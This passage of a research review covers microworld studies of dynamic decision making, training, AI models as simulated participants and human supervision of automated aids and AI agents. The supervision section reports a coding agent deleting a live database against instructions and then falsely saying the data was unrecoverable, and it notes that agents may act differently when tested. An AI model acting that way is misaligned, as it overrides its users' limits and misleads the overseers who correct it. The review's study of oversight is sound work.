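Other experts have also struggled. Boat owners and regulators overbuilt the fleet in Moxnes's fishing simulation, and natural resource managers did no better than students in the beer game. Errors in microworlds are therefore probably not due only to the use of students. Still, these experts were all new to the simulations. A manager at a real company can ask colleagues and may have had years to learn how the company responds to decisions.

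### Do scores predict success at work?

The employees in the table above came from many jobs around Heidelberg. After Danner and colleagues accounted for reasoning, the growth score still explained about 5 percent of the variation in supervisors' ratings. The score had practically no relation to income.

This does not show that the Tailorshop generally predicts job performance better than intelligence tests do. In this sample, the reasoning test was virtually unrelated to the supervisors' ratings (−0.03), although intelligence usually predicts job performance. Supervisors in different companies may have used different standards. *Beyond IQ* reached a similar conclusion with a second simulation and a broader intelligence test. Simulations added to the prediction of supervisors' ratings, while intelligence was the best predictor of income, social status and education. But the two samples have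 the same average age to two decimal places and seem to consist largely of the same employees, so *Beyond IQ* is not independent confirmation.

Kersting's independent study of police officers also found that performance in the simulation was linked to supervisors' ratings, even after accounting for intelligence, but it had only 73 participants. Together, the studies suggest that success in a simulation is modestly related to success at work, but too weakly to justify hiring or rejecting someone based on one run.

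### Choosing the size of a microworld

Dörner and Funke describe a "race for complexity" among early researchers, whose simulations ranged from about 20 variables in the Tailorshop to 60 in Moro and 2,000 in Lohhausen. The later dispute over minimal complex systems is largely about measuring ability, but it involves a trade-off that every experimenter faces. Each added variable makes the simulation more like a real town, but also gives participants another way to reach a situation that no other participant will face.

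The right size for a microworld depends on the question. Moxnes could rule out some explanations of overgrazing only by reducing his pasture to one stock and one decision. But nobody could have discovered thematic vagabonding (the mayors' habit of jumping between topics) in that pasture, because it has only one topic. Large simulations are therefore better for finding errors, and small ones for testing explanations of those errors. A researcher can also start with a small system and add delays or conflicting goals one at a time to see which causes the errors.

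Süß and Kretzschmar call for "ecologically valid" microworlds, meaning ones that reflect the demands of real life. *Design and validation of a simulated multitasking environment* notes, however, that researchers rarely define the term and do not agree on its meaning. That 2024 project had the narrower aim of studying the mental load on infantry squad leaders. Its researchers first analyzed what squad leaders do, then designed tasks that compete for attention as they would in an operation. The simulation can therefore be checked against a particular job, but the results may not apply to anyone else.

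### AI models as simulated participants

Recruiting enough people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing them with AI models. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave 11 models the instructions from nine published experiments on inventory, auctions, forecasting and other business decisions, then tested whether the models' answers supported the original conclusions.

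The best models reproduced the results of seven of the nine experiments. Like people, all 11 models overreacted to random changes when forecasting in stable conditions and underreacted in unstable ones. The models did worse when several participants had to interpret one another's behavior. In one experiment, customers had to judge a product partly by how long the wait was. The GPT models treated the absence of a queue as a bad sign but did not treat a long queue as a good one. Some other models made the opposite mistake, and no model reproduced both effects.

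Zhang and colleagues tested 11 language models in the beer game, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the finding that orders vary less when players can see one another's stock. But they required a p-value below 0.01, and the 2023 replication with people would have failed that test at both universities. Jiang and colleagues report its p-values as 0.048 and 0.221. DeepSeek-V3 did not reproduce the effect in Zhang's study but showed it clearly in Jiang's, so the result also depends on how researchers set up the game.

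The models were much worse at reproducing how widely people differ. Zhang and colleagues compared the models' answers with people's using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one set of answers would have to change to match the other. If three people order 20, 50 and 80 units and three simulated people all order 50, the averages are identical, but the distance is 20. For a large Llama model, differences in spread accounted for more than 70 percent of the distance in four experiments, including the beer game. In one inventory task, even strong models kept choosing the same few numbers, while people's orders covered a wide range.

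Asking the Llama model to explain its reasoning first often brought its average answer closer to people's but did little to make the spread of its answers more like theirs. When a model's explanation gave uncertain conditions as a reason to repeat the same order, its answers tended to match people's less well. Adjusting the settings that control randomness helped more consistently. But this random variation doesn't reproduce the differences between people, because a cautious person tends to be cautious every week, while added randomness may make a model's orders cautious one week and reckless the next.

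The AI agents' failure to reproduce the spread in people's orders matters because a few extreme players can determine how a supply chain behaves. In the 2023 replication, the average variance of people's orders was 8,434 at one university and 1,148 at the other, compared with 29 to 58 for the AI agents in Jiang's experiment. The medians were much closer. Some of the extreme human orders may have been typing mistakes, so AI agents should not necessarily match the human spread exactly. But a company that planned only for the typical player would be unprepared for the rest.

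Zhang and colleagues tested older models, none of them designed for extended reasoning. Newer models may be even less suitable as substitutes for people if they make fewer of the mistakes that researchers want to study. Jiang and colleagues found that the median variance in orders in the beer game was 23 for GPT-4.1 and 14 for GPT-5, a stronger reasoning model. But Joo and colleagues note that AI agents still fail to count the whole supply line, which contributes to the bullwhip effect in their games as it does in people's.

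## Whether people can be trained to control dynamic systems

Training can raise people's scores on the simulation they practice, help them understand how it works, or prepare them for a system they have never seen. A method that achieves one of these aims may not help with the others. Most experiments have tested only whether training raises scores, although managers and operators often need to be prepared for unfamiliar systems.

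### What training did for the mayors of Lohhausen

The Lohhausen study was partly an experiment on training, a fact that Funke says readers have often overlooked. The researchers divided the 48 mayors into three groups. The strategy group learned about feedback, critical variables, setting goals and changing priorities. The tactics group learned a set procedure for making decisions, called Zangemeister efficiency analysis. The control group received vague instruction in "creative thinking".

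Afterward, the strategy and tactics groups rated their training as moderately helpful, while the control group thought its own was of very little use. Yet the three groups governed equally well. In a passage from *The Logic of Failure* quoted on Isegoria, Dörner says the training gave people "verbal intelligence", meaning that they had new concepts for talking about their problems but were no better at solving them.

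Each group had so few mayors that the experiment could have detected only a large benefit. Even so, the ratings give reason for caution about judging a course by asking trainees whether it helped.

### Practice, watching and diagrams

People who practice on a simulation get better at that simulation. Kretzschmar and Süß (2015), in *A study on the training of complex problem solving competence*, call this finding consistent but "quite trivial". Funke describes a 1992 experiment by Heineken and colleagues in which people tried to control a simulated temperature for 1,200 steps, with delays of different lengths. Longer delays made control worse, and telling people about the delay in advance did not help, but even those with a long delay eventually learned to control the temperature.

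Better control does not always bring better understanding. In a 1988 experiment by Funke and Müller, some people explored a system themselves while others watched someone else do it. Those who explored it controlled it better afterward, but those who only watched drew better causal diagrams. But Berry found in 1991 that people learned nothing from watching an experimenter run a system unless the relationships in it were easy to see.

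Giving people a correct diagram of a system's structure has had mixed results. In Putz-Osterloh and Lüer's 1981 experiment, Tailorshop players with a diagram did better after 15 simulated months than players without one. In 1993, Putz-Osterloh gave people a diagram of another system, and they controlled it no better than people who had none. But when she changed the system, the people who had seen the diagram did better. Knowing the structure may therefore help most when a familiar approach stops working, and a test on the original system would not show that benefit.

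### Ten minutes of advice

Other researchers have tried short training that gives no information about the particular simulation. In *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection*, one class of graduate business students saw eight slides about the steps of a decision, from setting goals to checking results, before running the simulated company Choco Fine. They kept a handout with questions about what they had done well, what they could do better and how they could use the steps more effectively. A second class ran the company without this training.

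In *Metacognitive Prompting Aids Dynamic Decision-Making*, Evans, Güss and Boot (2011) interrupted some students halfway through a ten-minute simulated forest fire to ask what they understood, what they did not understand and what they would do differently. A second group solved anagrams during the break, and a third group had no break.

Hermida and Güss (2024), in *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, used 16 of the 24 errors that Dörner and Güss had collected. An experimenter went through the list with half of the students before they ran either Choco Fine or Winfire, while the other half saw it only afterward.

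| Training | People analyzed | Measure | With training | Without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision steps and reflection questions | 65 | Average balance in Choco Fine | $1.66 million | $1.22 million |
| Questions halfway through a fire | 69, including the anagram group | Forest saved | 79% | 61% |
| List of errors | 76 | Final capital in Choco Fine | $1.27 million | $0.96 million |
| List of errors | 99 | Area saved in Winfire (median) | 97% | 84% |

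All four comparisons favor training, but the first is weaker than it looks. The company started with $2.18 million, and the trained students still lost money, though less than the untrained students did. The two groups also came from different classes, and other differences between the classes could have contributed to the gap. The paper says that less reflective people benefited most, but that difference was not statistically significant.

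In the forest fire simulation, students who solved anagrams saved 68 percent of the forest, not significantly less than the 79 percent saved by students who answered the questions. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from the break. Records of the students' commands also suggest this. Trucks and helicopters sprayed water only if the player had switched on an "extinguish" command. Thirty seconds after the break, the command was on for an average of 4.8 of the six units in the question group and 4.6 in the anagram group, compared with 3.6 in the group without a break. A pause may have been enough for people to notice a basic control they had neglected.

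The study of error training provides better evidence because Hermida and Güss assigned people to the groups at random. The result in Winfire was clear, but the smaller difference in Choco Fine could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The untrained students received no instruction in place of the list, so the extra attention may have helped the trained ones. The list might also be less useful in other simulations, because Dörner and Güss had collected many of the errors from Winfire and Choco Fine.

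It is also unclear how the list helped. In Winfire, trained students varied their commands more during the first minute, and people who did so tended to save more. In Choco Fine, the researchers found no difference in the measured behaviors. Some of the list's warnings are opposites, so students still had to work out which one applied.

These short courses may have succeeded where Lohhausen's failed because some of them reminded people to use the advice. The business students kept their handout, and the fire chiefs answered questions during the task. In Berry and Broadbent's sugar factory, too, instruction improved control only when people also thought aloud. But reminders cannot fully explain the difference, because Putz-Osterloh had asked people about their own approach in the 1980s and it had not helped.

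### Learning accumulation by analogy

*Understanding stocks and flows through analogy* (Gonzalez and Wong, 2011) tested whether comparing two problems helps people with the department store task. Participants first studied a graph about water in a tank and another about money in a bank account. Instructions explained when each stock would rise and fall. Participants then sketched the stocks and wrote down what the two problems had in common.

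In both practice problems, the stock rose and then fell for some participants, as it does in the store, and behaved differently for others. The researchers also varied whether the practice graphs looked like the store graph, with the same number of time periods and similar values. The first experiment had 63 participants and the second had 83.

| Practice problems | Fullest store, first experiment | Emptiest store, first experiment | Fullest store, second experiment | Emptiest store, second experiment |
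|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same stock pattern, similar graph | 75% | 80% | 74% | 79% |
| Same stock pattern, different graph | 50% | 58% | 57% | 52% |
| Different stock pattern, similar graph | 39% | 33% | 62% | 71% |
| Different stock pattern, different graph | 46% | 46% | 60% | 40% |

The people in the top row did best, but their practice graphs were nearly identical to the test graph. The instructions had already told them when inflow exceeded outflow, so they could have reused those answers without understanding the principle. When the practice graphs looked different from the test graph, having the same stock pattern made no clear difference to performance.

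In the second experiment, 25 people drew both practice stocks incorrectly. Among them, 75 percent of those whose practice problems shared the store's pattern knew when the store was emptiest, compared with 31 percent of the others. This result is encouraging, but the two groups had only 12 and 13 people, so it needs a larger test. Because every participant received the instructions and made a comparison, the experiments cannot show whether comparing problems teaches more than a good explanation would.

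### Discussing the results before trying again

A debriefing takes place after people have tried to run a system. In *Improving Decision Making and Learning in Dynamic Tasks*, Qudrat-Ullah (2016) had more than 90 executive MBA students manage a fishing fleet twice. In each of 30 periods, they ordered ships and decided how much of the fleet to use. Between the two runs, one group discussed an expert's solution and compared it with their own. Another discussed how the system's structure, including its feedback and delays, had produced what they saw. The control group took a short break and was not allowed to discuss the task.

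Both kinds of debriefing improved performance, but discussing the structure helped more. Students who discussed it also scored highest on questions about how the variables were connected and what strategy to use. They made decisions faster than the students who saw the expert's solution, although Qudrat-Ullah had expected them to be slower.

This experiment suggests that training can improve both control and understanding. Perhaps the students found the explanation easier to use because they had just seen the system respond to their own decisions. The differences were statistically significant, but the paper doesn't report how large they were. No group did significantly better than the benchmark rule used to judge performance, and no students went on to manage a different system.

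### Five simulations as preparation for a sixth

Transfer means applying what was learned on one task to a different task. Kretzschmar and Süß found only a few studies that had tested it, each with one system for training and one for the test. In a 2005 experiment by Jensen, people practiced on a simulation of rabbits and foxes and then applied what they had learned to one of reindeer and lichen. But both systems involve animals and their food supply, so people may have learned something that applies only to systems of that kind.

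Dörner had proposed a broader approach called flexibility training, in which people practice on several very different systems so that they gradually separate general methods from the details of each case. For example, someone who has installed software on several operating systems may learn to consult the help pages first, which is useful on a new system even if every command is different.

To test this, Kretzschmar and Süß randomly assigned students to a training group or a control group, and 110 of them completed the study. The trained students spent about six and a half hours over a week with five microworlds: an abstract system with three sliders, a magazine publisher, a coal-fired power station, the Tailorshop and a forest fire. They explored each one freely before trying to reach a goal, but received no hints or coaching. Both groups then ran FSYS, the forestry company with invented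 trees and pests.

| Result in the forestry company | Trained group | Control group | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the company, out of 11 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.55 |
| Control score, out of 100 | 58.4 | 57.1 | 0.05 |

The trained students learned more about the new company but did not run it noticeably better. They had scored about half a standard deviation higher than the control group on a reasoning test before the training, but accounting for this did not change the results. The control group did nothing in place of the training, and 49 of the 159 students who signed up did not finish.

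The study could easily have missed a modest improvement in control from the extra knowledge. Across all the students, knowledge and control scores correlated at 0.53. If that link were entirely causal, the gain in knowledge should have raised the control score by about 0.29 standard deviations (0.53 × 0.55), or 7 points. The observed difference was one point, but with 55 students in each group, it is compatible with a true gain of up to about 10 points.

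The 2017 experiment that Weise cites also tested transfer in 165 people. Those who had practiced on MicroDYN's small systems did better on a harder system that changed every second. This benefit seems to have come from setting all inputs to zero and waiting. Practice on the harder system did not help with MicroDYN, possibly because keeping up with the constant changes left people little attention for learning general lessons.

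Years of real experience do not necessarily transfer either. Funke describes a 1981 study by Reither in which technical advisers with about ten years' experience in developing countries and volunteers just starting such work ran a simulation of a developing country. The advisers were more willing to make decisions and used a wider range of measures, but they stuck to standard strategies when conditions changed. In both groups, starvation greatly reduced the simulated population within 20 years. Funke leaves open whether the advisers had learned little from their work or the simulation did not capture what they knew.

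### Why exploring may transfer better than controlling

If skill rests on remembered cases, that would help explain why the trained students learned more about the forestry company without running it better. Remembering which price sold the most shirts does not help someone decide when to cut down trees. Even a rule that sounds general may work only in some systems. For example, always correcting 80 percent of the error can work when the delay is short but not when it is longer.

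Methods for learning how a system works are less tied to one system than remembered details are. Suppose someone has run five systems and learned most in each by changing one input and waiting. The inputs differed, but the method worked each time. In a sixth system, the remembered prices and valve settings will be useless, but the method may still work. Someone who has spent the same number of hours on a single system has a harder time telling which lessons apply only there. Spiro and colleagues recommend varied cases to medical students for a similar reason.

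This explanation is a guess, because Kretzschmar and Süß did not measure whether the trained students explored the forestry company differently. They also suggest that their training may have focused too little on control, since it encouraged students to explore but did not guide them in using what they found. A more guided course could, for example, teach people to make small corrections in an unstable system and then let them practice on several systems with different delays.

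### Choosing training for each aim

The best-supported training for people who will run one known system is practice on a close copy of it. Discussing the system's structure between attempts can improve both their control and their understanding. People who also need to cope when the system changes should study its structure, even if this does not raise their scores at first.

Preparing people for a system they have never seen is harder. There is better evidence that practice on varied systems teaches people to investigate a new system than that it teaches them to control one. Teaching people the short list of errors takes only ten minutes, and it improved their control of an unfamiliar simulation, clearly in one case and perhaps in the other. But Hermida and Güss tested each person on a single simulation immediately afterward. A stronger test would give the control group an equally long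 talk on something else and then, several weeks later, have everyone run two simulations that were not used to compile the list.

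## What the findings imply for supervising automation and AI

Someone who supervises an automated system mostly watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that by the time a supervisor has to take over, the process is probably behaving abnormally and needs unusual actions. The supervisor should therefore be more skilled than an ordinary operator, but gets less practice because the machine does the routine work.

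Researchers have studied this job with the Cabin Air Management System, a microworld that simulates a spacecraft's life-support equipment. It is the main example in Sauer, Wastell and Hockey's *A conceptual framework for designing micro-worlds for complex work domains* (2000).

### Watching over a space cabin

The equipment normally keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm comes on, and the supervisor has to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair takes. Meanwhile, they record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

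In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) gave this job to 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and the other three had a computer aid that diagnosed each fault. The simplest version gave only the diagnosis, another also listed what to do, and the most automated version carried out those steps itself once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Students could check a diagnosis by opening two to four readings, such as a tank level or a flow rate. For the most complex faults, they also had to change a setting and watch the effect.

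All the students had passed a test on the faults the day before. The experimenters told those with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. Everyone worked without an aid in the first and last of five 40-minute blocks. In the middle three blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

As long as the aid was right, students who used it ordered the correct repair almost every time, while students without it did so 91 percent of the time. The table shows what happened when the aid was wrong.

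| Help from the aid | Students who ordered the wrong repair |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair | 5 of 14 |

The results of the group without an aid show that the fault was not too difficult to diagnose. Simple laziness does not explain most of the errors either, because 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but these 11 spent no longer on those readings than on earlier ones, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing".

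In the last block, all the students worked without the aid again. They diagnosed faults faster than in the first block, so using the aid had not stopped them from learning. But students whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse than at the start at keeping the oxygen level within range by hand, while those with the other two aids had improved. The effect was weak, but the students had used the aid for only two hours. People who rely on automation for years may lose more skill.

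### Practice with automation that fails

The 88 students in the second experiment all used the most automated aid. For half of them, it gave a wrong diagnosis at the start. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the final error, no earlier failure | Followed the final error, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
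| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid fail once early on reduced the share of students who followed its final error from 20 to 5 percent. The numbers are small, and one more mistake among those who had seen a failure would have made the difference statistically nonsignificant. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail also checked more thoroughly, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. They kept this up even as their trust in the aid recovered.

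The researchers stopped the simulation after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

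Practice with failures seems to help only with the kind of failure that people have practiced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 23 students with an aid that both raised the alarm and diagnosed the fault. For about half of the students, the aid missed two of ten faults during practice. The others were only told that it might fail. During the test, those who had practiced with missed alarms checked more readings in quiet periods. When the aid first missed a fault, 18 percent of this group failed to notice in time, compared with 80 percent of the others. By the second miss, the difference had almost disappeared, because the others had seen a miss too.

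When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also summarize an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that found the reverse pattern. Students who had practiced with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was on.

Experts make similar mistakes. In a 2001 experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. An aid improved their decisions when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid. A wrong aid did more harm if it also recommended what to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent people from relying too much on such aids. The cabin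 experiments are more encouraging, but they tested people within hours of the failures and on the same simulation.

### How supervising an AI agent differs

Supervising the cabin is more like supervising an AI agent than most microworld tasks are, because the person mainly watches. But the cabin has only nine possible faults, and a person can check most diagnoses with a few readings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce plans, commands and messages faster than anyone can review them properly. The person in charge is often also the user, who wants the work finished. Some agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which developers call approval fatigue.

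Microworlds follow fixed rules, but an AI company can replace the model behind an agent at any time. An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, so a supervisor who has seen it only in tests may misjudge how it will behave in real use.

A supervisor can ask an AI agent what it did and why, which was impossible with the cabin's aid, but the answer may be false. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. A supervisor who believed it might not have tried to recover the data.

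Even a simple AI system can give its supervisor too much to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists reviewed an AI model's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted to know more about what it could do and how it decided. The workshops collected experiences and ideas for better displays, so they do not show whether such information would help people catch more errors.

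### Which earlier findings carry over

Most of the other microworld findings come from people who controlled a system themselves. Researchers have tested some of these findings on automation or AI agents. Others plausibly apply to supervision because related evidence supports them, but applying the rest is speculative because it relies mainly on analogy.

A good record can plausibly hide how little a supervisor understands. In the sugar factory, good controllers saw the same few situations repeatedly, and someone supervising an agent that works well also sees a narrow range of situations. For example, someone who has watched a coding agent pass its tests 200 times has not learned what it does when the tests are broken.

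The cabin experiments give this idea mixed support. One failure made students check more, but those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow a wrong one than those who had seen five. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2013), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, attributes some overreliance to long periods without a failure, and 20 faults may have been too few to produce this effect. The students also opened most of the necessary readings each time. This probably helped them stay good at diagnosis, but a supervisor who only clicks "approve" doesn't get that practice.

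Delays lead people to overcorrect in microworlds, but applying this finding to supervisors of AI agents is speculative. Suppose an AI purchasing agent buys too little, and its manager tells it to order 20 percent more. If goods take three weeks to arrive and the manager repeats the instruction each week until stock rises, three instructions will have increased orders by 73 percent. Fire chiefs and beer game players risk the same mistake when they forget what is already on its way. But a supervisor can pause the agent, and may be more likely to react too late than too strongly.

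There is better evidence that an agent's errors build on one another. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which language models used their own earlier false claims as premises for new ones. In another experiment, putting mistaken steps into a model's context made its later steps less accurate, except in versions designed to reason at length before answering.

Yan and colleagues also analyzed records of AI agents at work, including 163 sessions with coding agents. The timing of earlier errors helped predict later ones, even after the researchers allowed for differences between projects. They call the analysis exploratory, and the error labels are provisional. Some sessions may have been harder in ways the analysis missed, in which case one error could predict the next without causing it.

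Their model uses a formula first developed for events that come in clusters. In simplified form, it is:

*error rate now = base rate + a × (e^(−b × time since first error) + e^(−b × time since second error) + …)*

Here *a* is how much each error raises the rate, and *b* is how fast the effect fades. Suppose the base rate is 0.2 errors an hour, *a* is 1 and *b* is 2. The rate jumps to 1.2 an hour right after an error, then falls to 0.57 after half an hour and 0.34 after an hour if nothing else goes wrong. Each error leads directly to an average of *a*/*b*, or 0.5, further errors. These lead to more, so the average total is two errors for each original one, including the original. If a supervisor's checking halves *a*, the total falls to 1.33.

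Yan and colleagues used this model to train a program that decides when a human should take over, how much to check and when to let the agent continue. In simulations, the program did better than leaving either the human or the agent in charge all the time. No people took part, and the model assumes that checking keeps errors from spreading and that the supervisor notices each error promptly. If the supervisor were slow to notice, errors could accumulate before anyone stepped in.

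Errors can also pile up without causing one another. Suppose an agent adds five faults to a program each week and reviewers remove three. After ten weeks, the program has 20 faults. The agent then improves and adds only four a week, but reviewers still remove three, so after another ten weeks there are 30. The results of the department store task make it plausible that many supervisors would see fewer new faults each week and assume the total was falling too.

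Studies find that simplified beliefs about AI agents are common among their users. In one study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026), Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues write that people struggle to form an accurate picture of how AI systems behave, and that explanations do not reliably help them tell when a system will fail.

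The evidence is mixed on whether such beliefs resist correction, as the medical students' explanation of heart failure did. The students in the cabin experiments changed how they worked after a single failure, which suggests that a belief about reliability can change quickly. But students who had seen the aid miss alarms still trusted its diagnoses. They may have thought the two functions were separate, much as a medical student might decide that evidence against an idea applies only to healthy hearts. Supervisors may therefore treat an agent's failure as an exception and keep their general view of how it works.

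The risk that remembered cases will mislead a supervisor after an update is more speculative. A supervisor who remembers 30 safe database changes will expect the next one to be safe, but if the company has replaced the model, those memories are of a different system. Instance-based learning theory predicts that recent cases count most, so the supervisor should adapt as new ones come in. But this would be too slow for a rare and serious error, which might not appear until it did damage. A supervisor may also waste hours checking for a remembered weakness that the update has fixed.

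### What the law expects supervisors to understand

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers are expected to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs and watch for anomalies. They must also stay alert to their tendency to rely on the system too much, and be able to override it.

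Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the reason for such demands is that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to do something about it. The students in the first cabin experiment had both, and had been warned to check. Yet 18 of the 42 who used an aid followed the wrong diagnosis, so a legal duty to understand a system and stay alert may not be enough to make oversight work.

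How much understanding a supervisor needs also depends on the job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when an AI system fails from detecting its errors. Someone who takes over may manage with a practical skill they cannot explain, as players of the sugar factory simulation did. But to detect a wrong diagnosis, a supervisor has to know which readings to expect if the diagnosis were correct.

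An organization that wants to know whether its supervisors are effective should therefore measure their performance as well as their knowledge. The second cabin experiment shows one way to do this. The questions asked after the planned error distinguished people who had not looked from people who had looked without taking anything in, which a written test about the equipment could not have done.

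Some oversight jobs may also be impossible to do well. Mitchell and colleagues point out that official guidance includes little about whether people can realistically meet its demands at every decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

### Ways to make supervision work better

Practice with deliberate errors has the best evidence. The results on missed alarms suggest that this practice should cover every important way a system can fail. For a coding agent, this could include a wrong explanation of a bug, a harmful command and a false report of success. Supervisors would probably need new practice after a major update, since the new model may fail in other ways. The evidence comes from students running a simulated cabin, so organizations would still have to test whether such practice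 works with AI agents.

Another option is to leave part of the work to people. Manzey and colleagues suggest an aid that recommends actions but lets the supervisor carry them out, because only the students with automatic repair failed to improve at manual control. However, half of the students who used this kind of aid followed its wrong diagnosis, the highest share of any group. Doing some of the work by hand may preserve the skill needed to take over, but it does not seem to protect people from bad advice.

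It is less clear whether supervisors should learn the principles behind a system or procedures for dealing with its faults. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) review studies in which operators who had learned procedures did as well as those who had learned principles, even with new faults. But in a 1988 study, people who were told how a system's parts worked diagnosed new faults better than people who had learned rules of thumb. Principles are harder to teach for AI agents, because even the developers can't fully explain how a model reaches a decision.

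Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses that make users think, and displays that help them catch up on what an agent has been doing. They also recommend that employers rotate supervisors and give them regular practice in the work itself. A 2002 cabin experiment provides a little evidence for pauses. People spent more time checking when they had a fixed period to veto the aid's plan before it acted. They were also better at working without the aid later. But Manzey and colleagues note that differences in time pressure and the effects of practice make this result hard to interpret.

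A pause will not help much if supervisors look at the information without thinking about it, so a display could prompt them to enter the key reading or state their own diagnosis before it shows the agent's. People tend to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own. Having supervisors enter a reading would also reveal mistakes like that of the three students who thought the nitrogen flow was normal. Doing this for every decision would take too long, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

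Supervisors with limited time could follow the model by Yan and colleagues and check more closely after an error. The records of agents at work support this, but the benefit to real supervisors is untested. Supervisors would also still need to make some random checks, because an agent can fail without leaving an obvious sign.

Gaube and colleagues propose dividing supervision among several people. One person could check individual outputs as they appear, while another looks at results over days or weeks and can have the system changed or retrained. The second person would be better able to notice a growing backlog of faults that each look minor. This division is reasonable, but the proposal comes from expert discussions and worked examples. Showing how many more errors such a team catches would require comparing it with a single supervisor.
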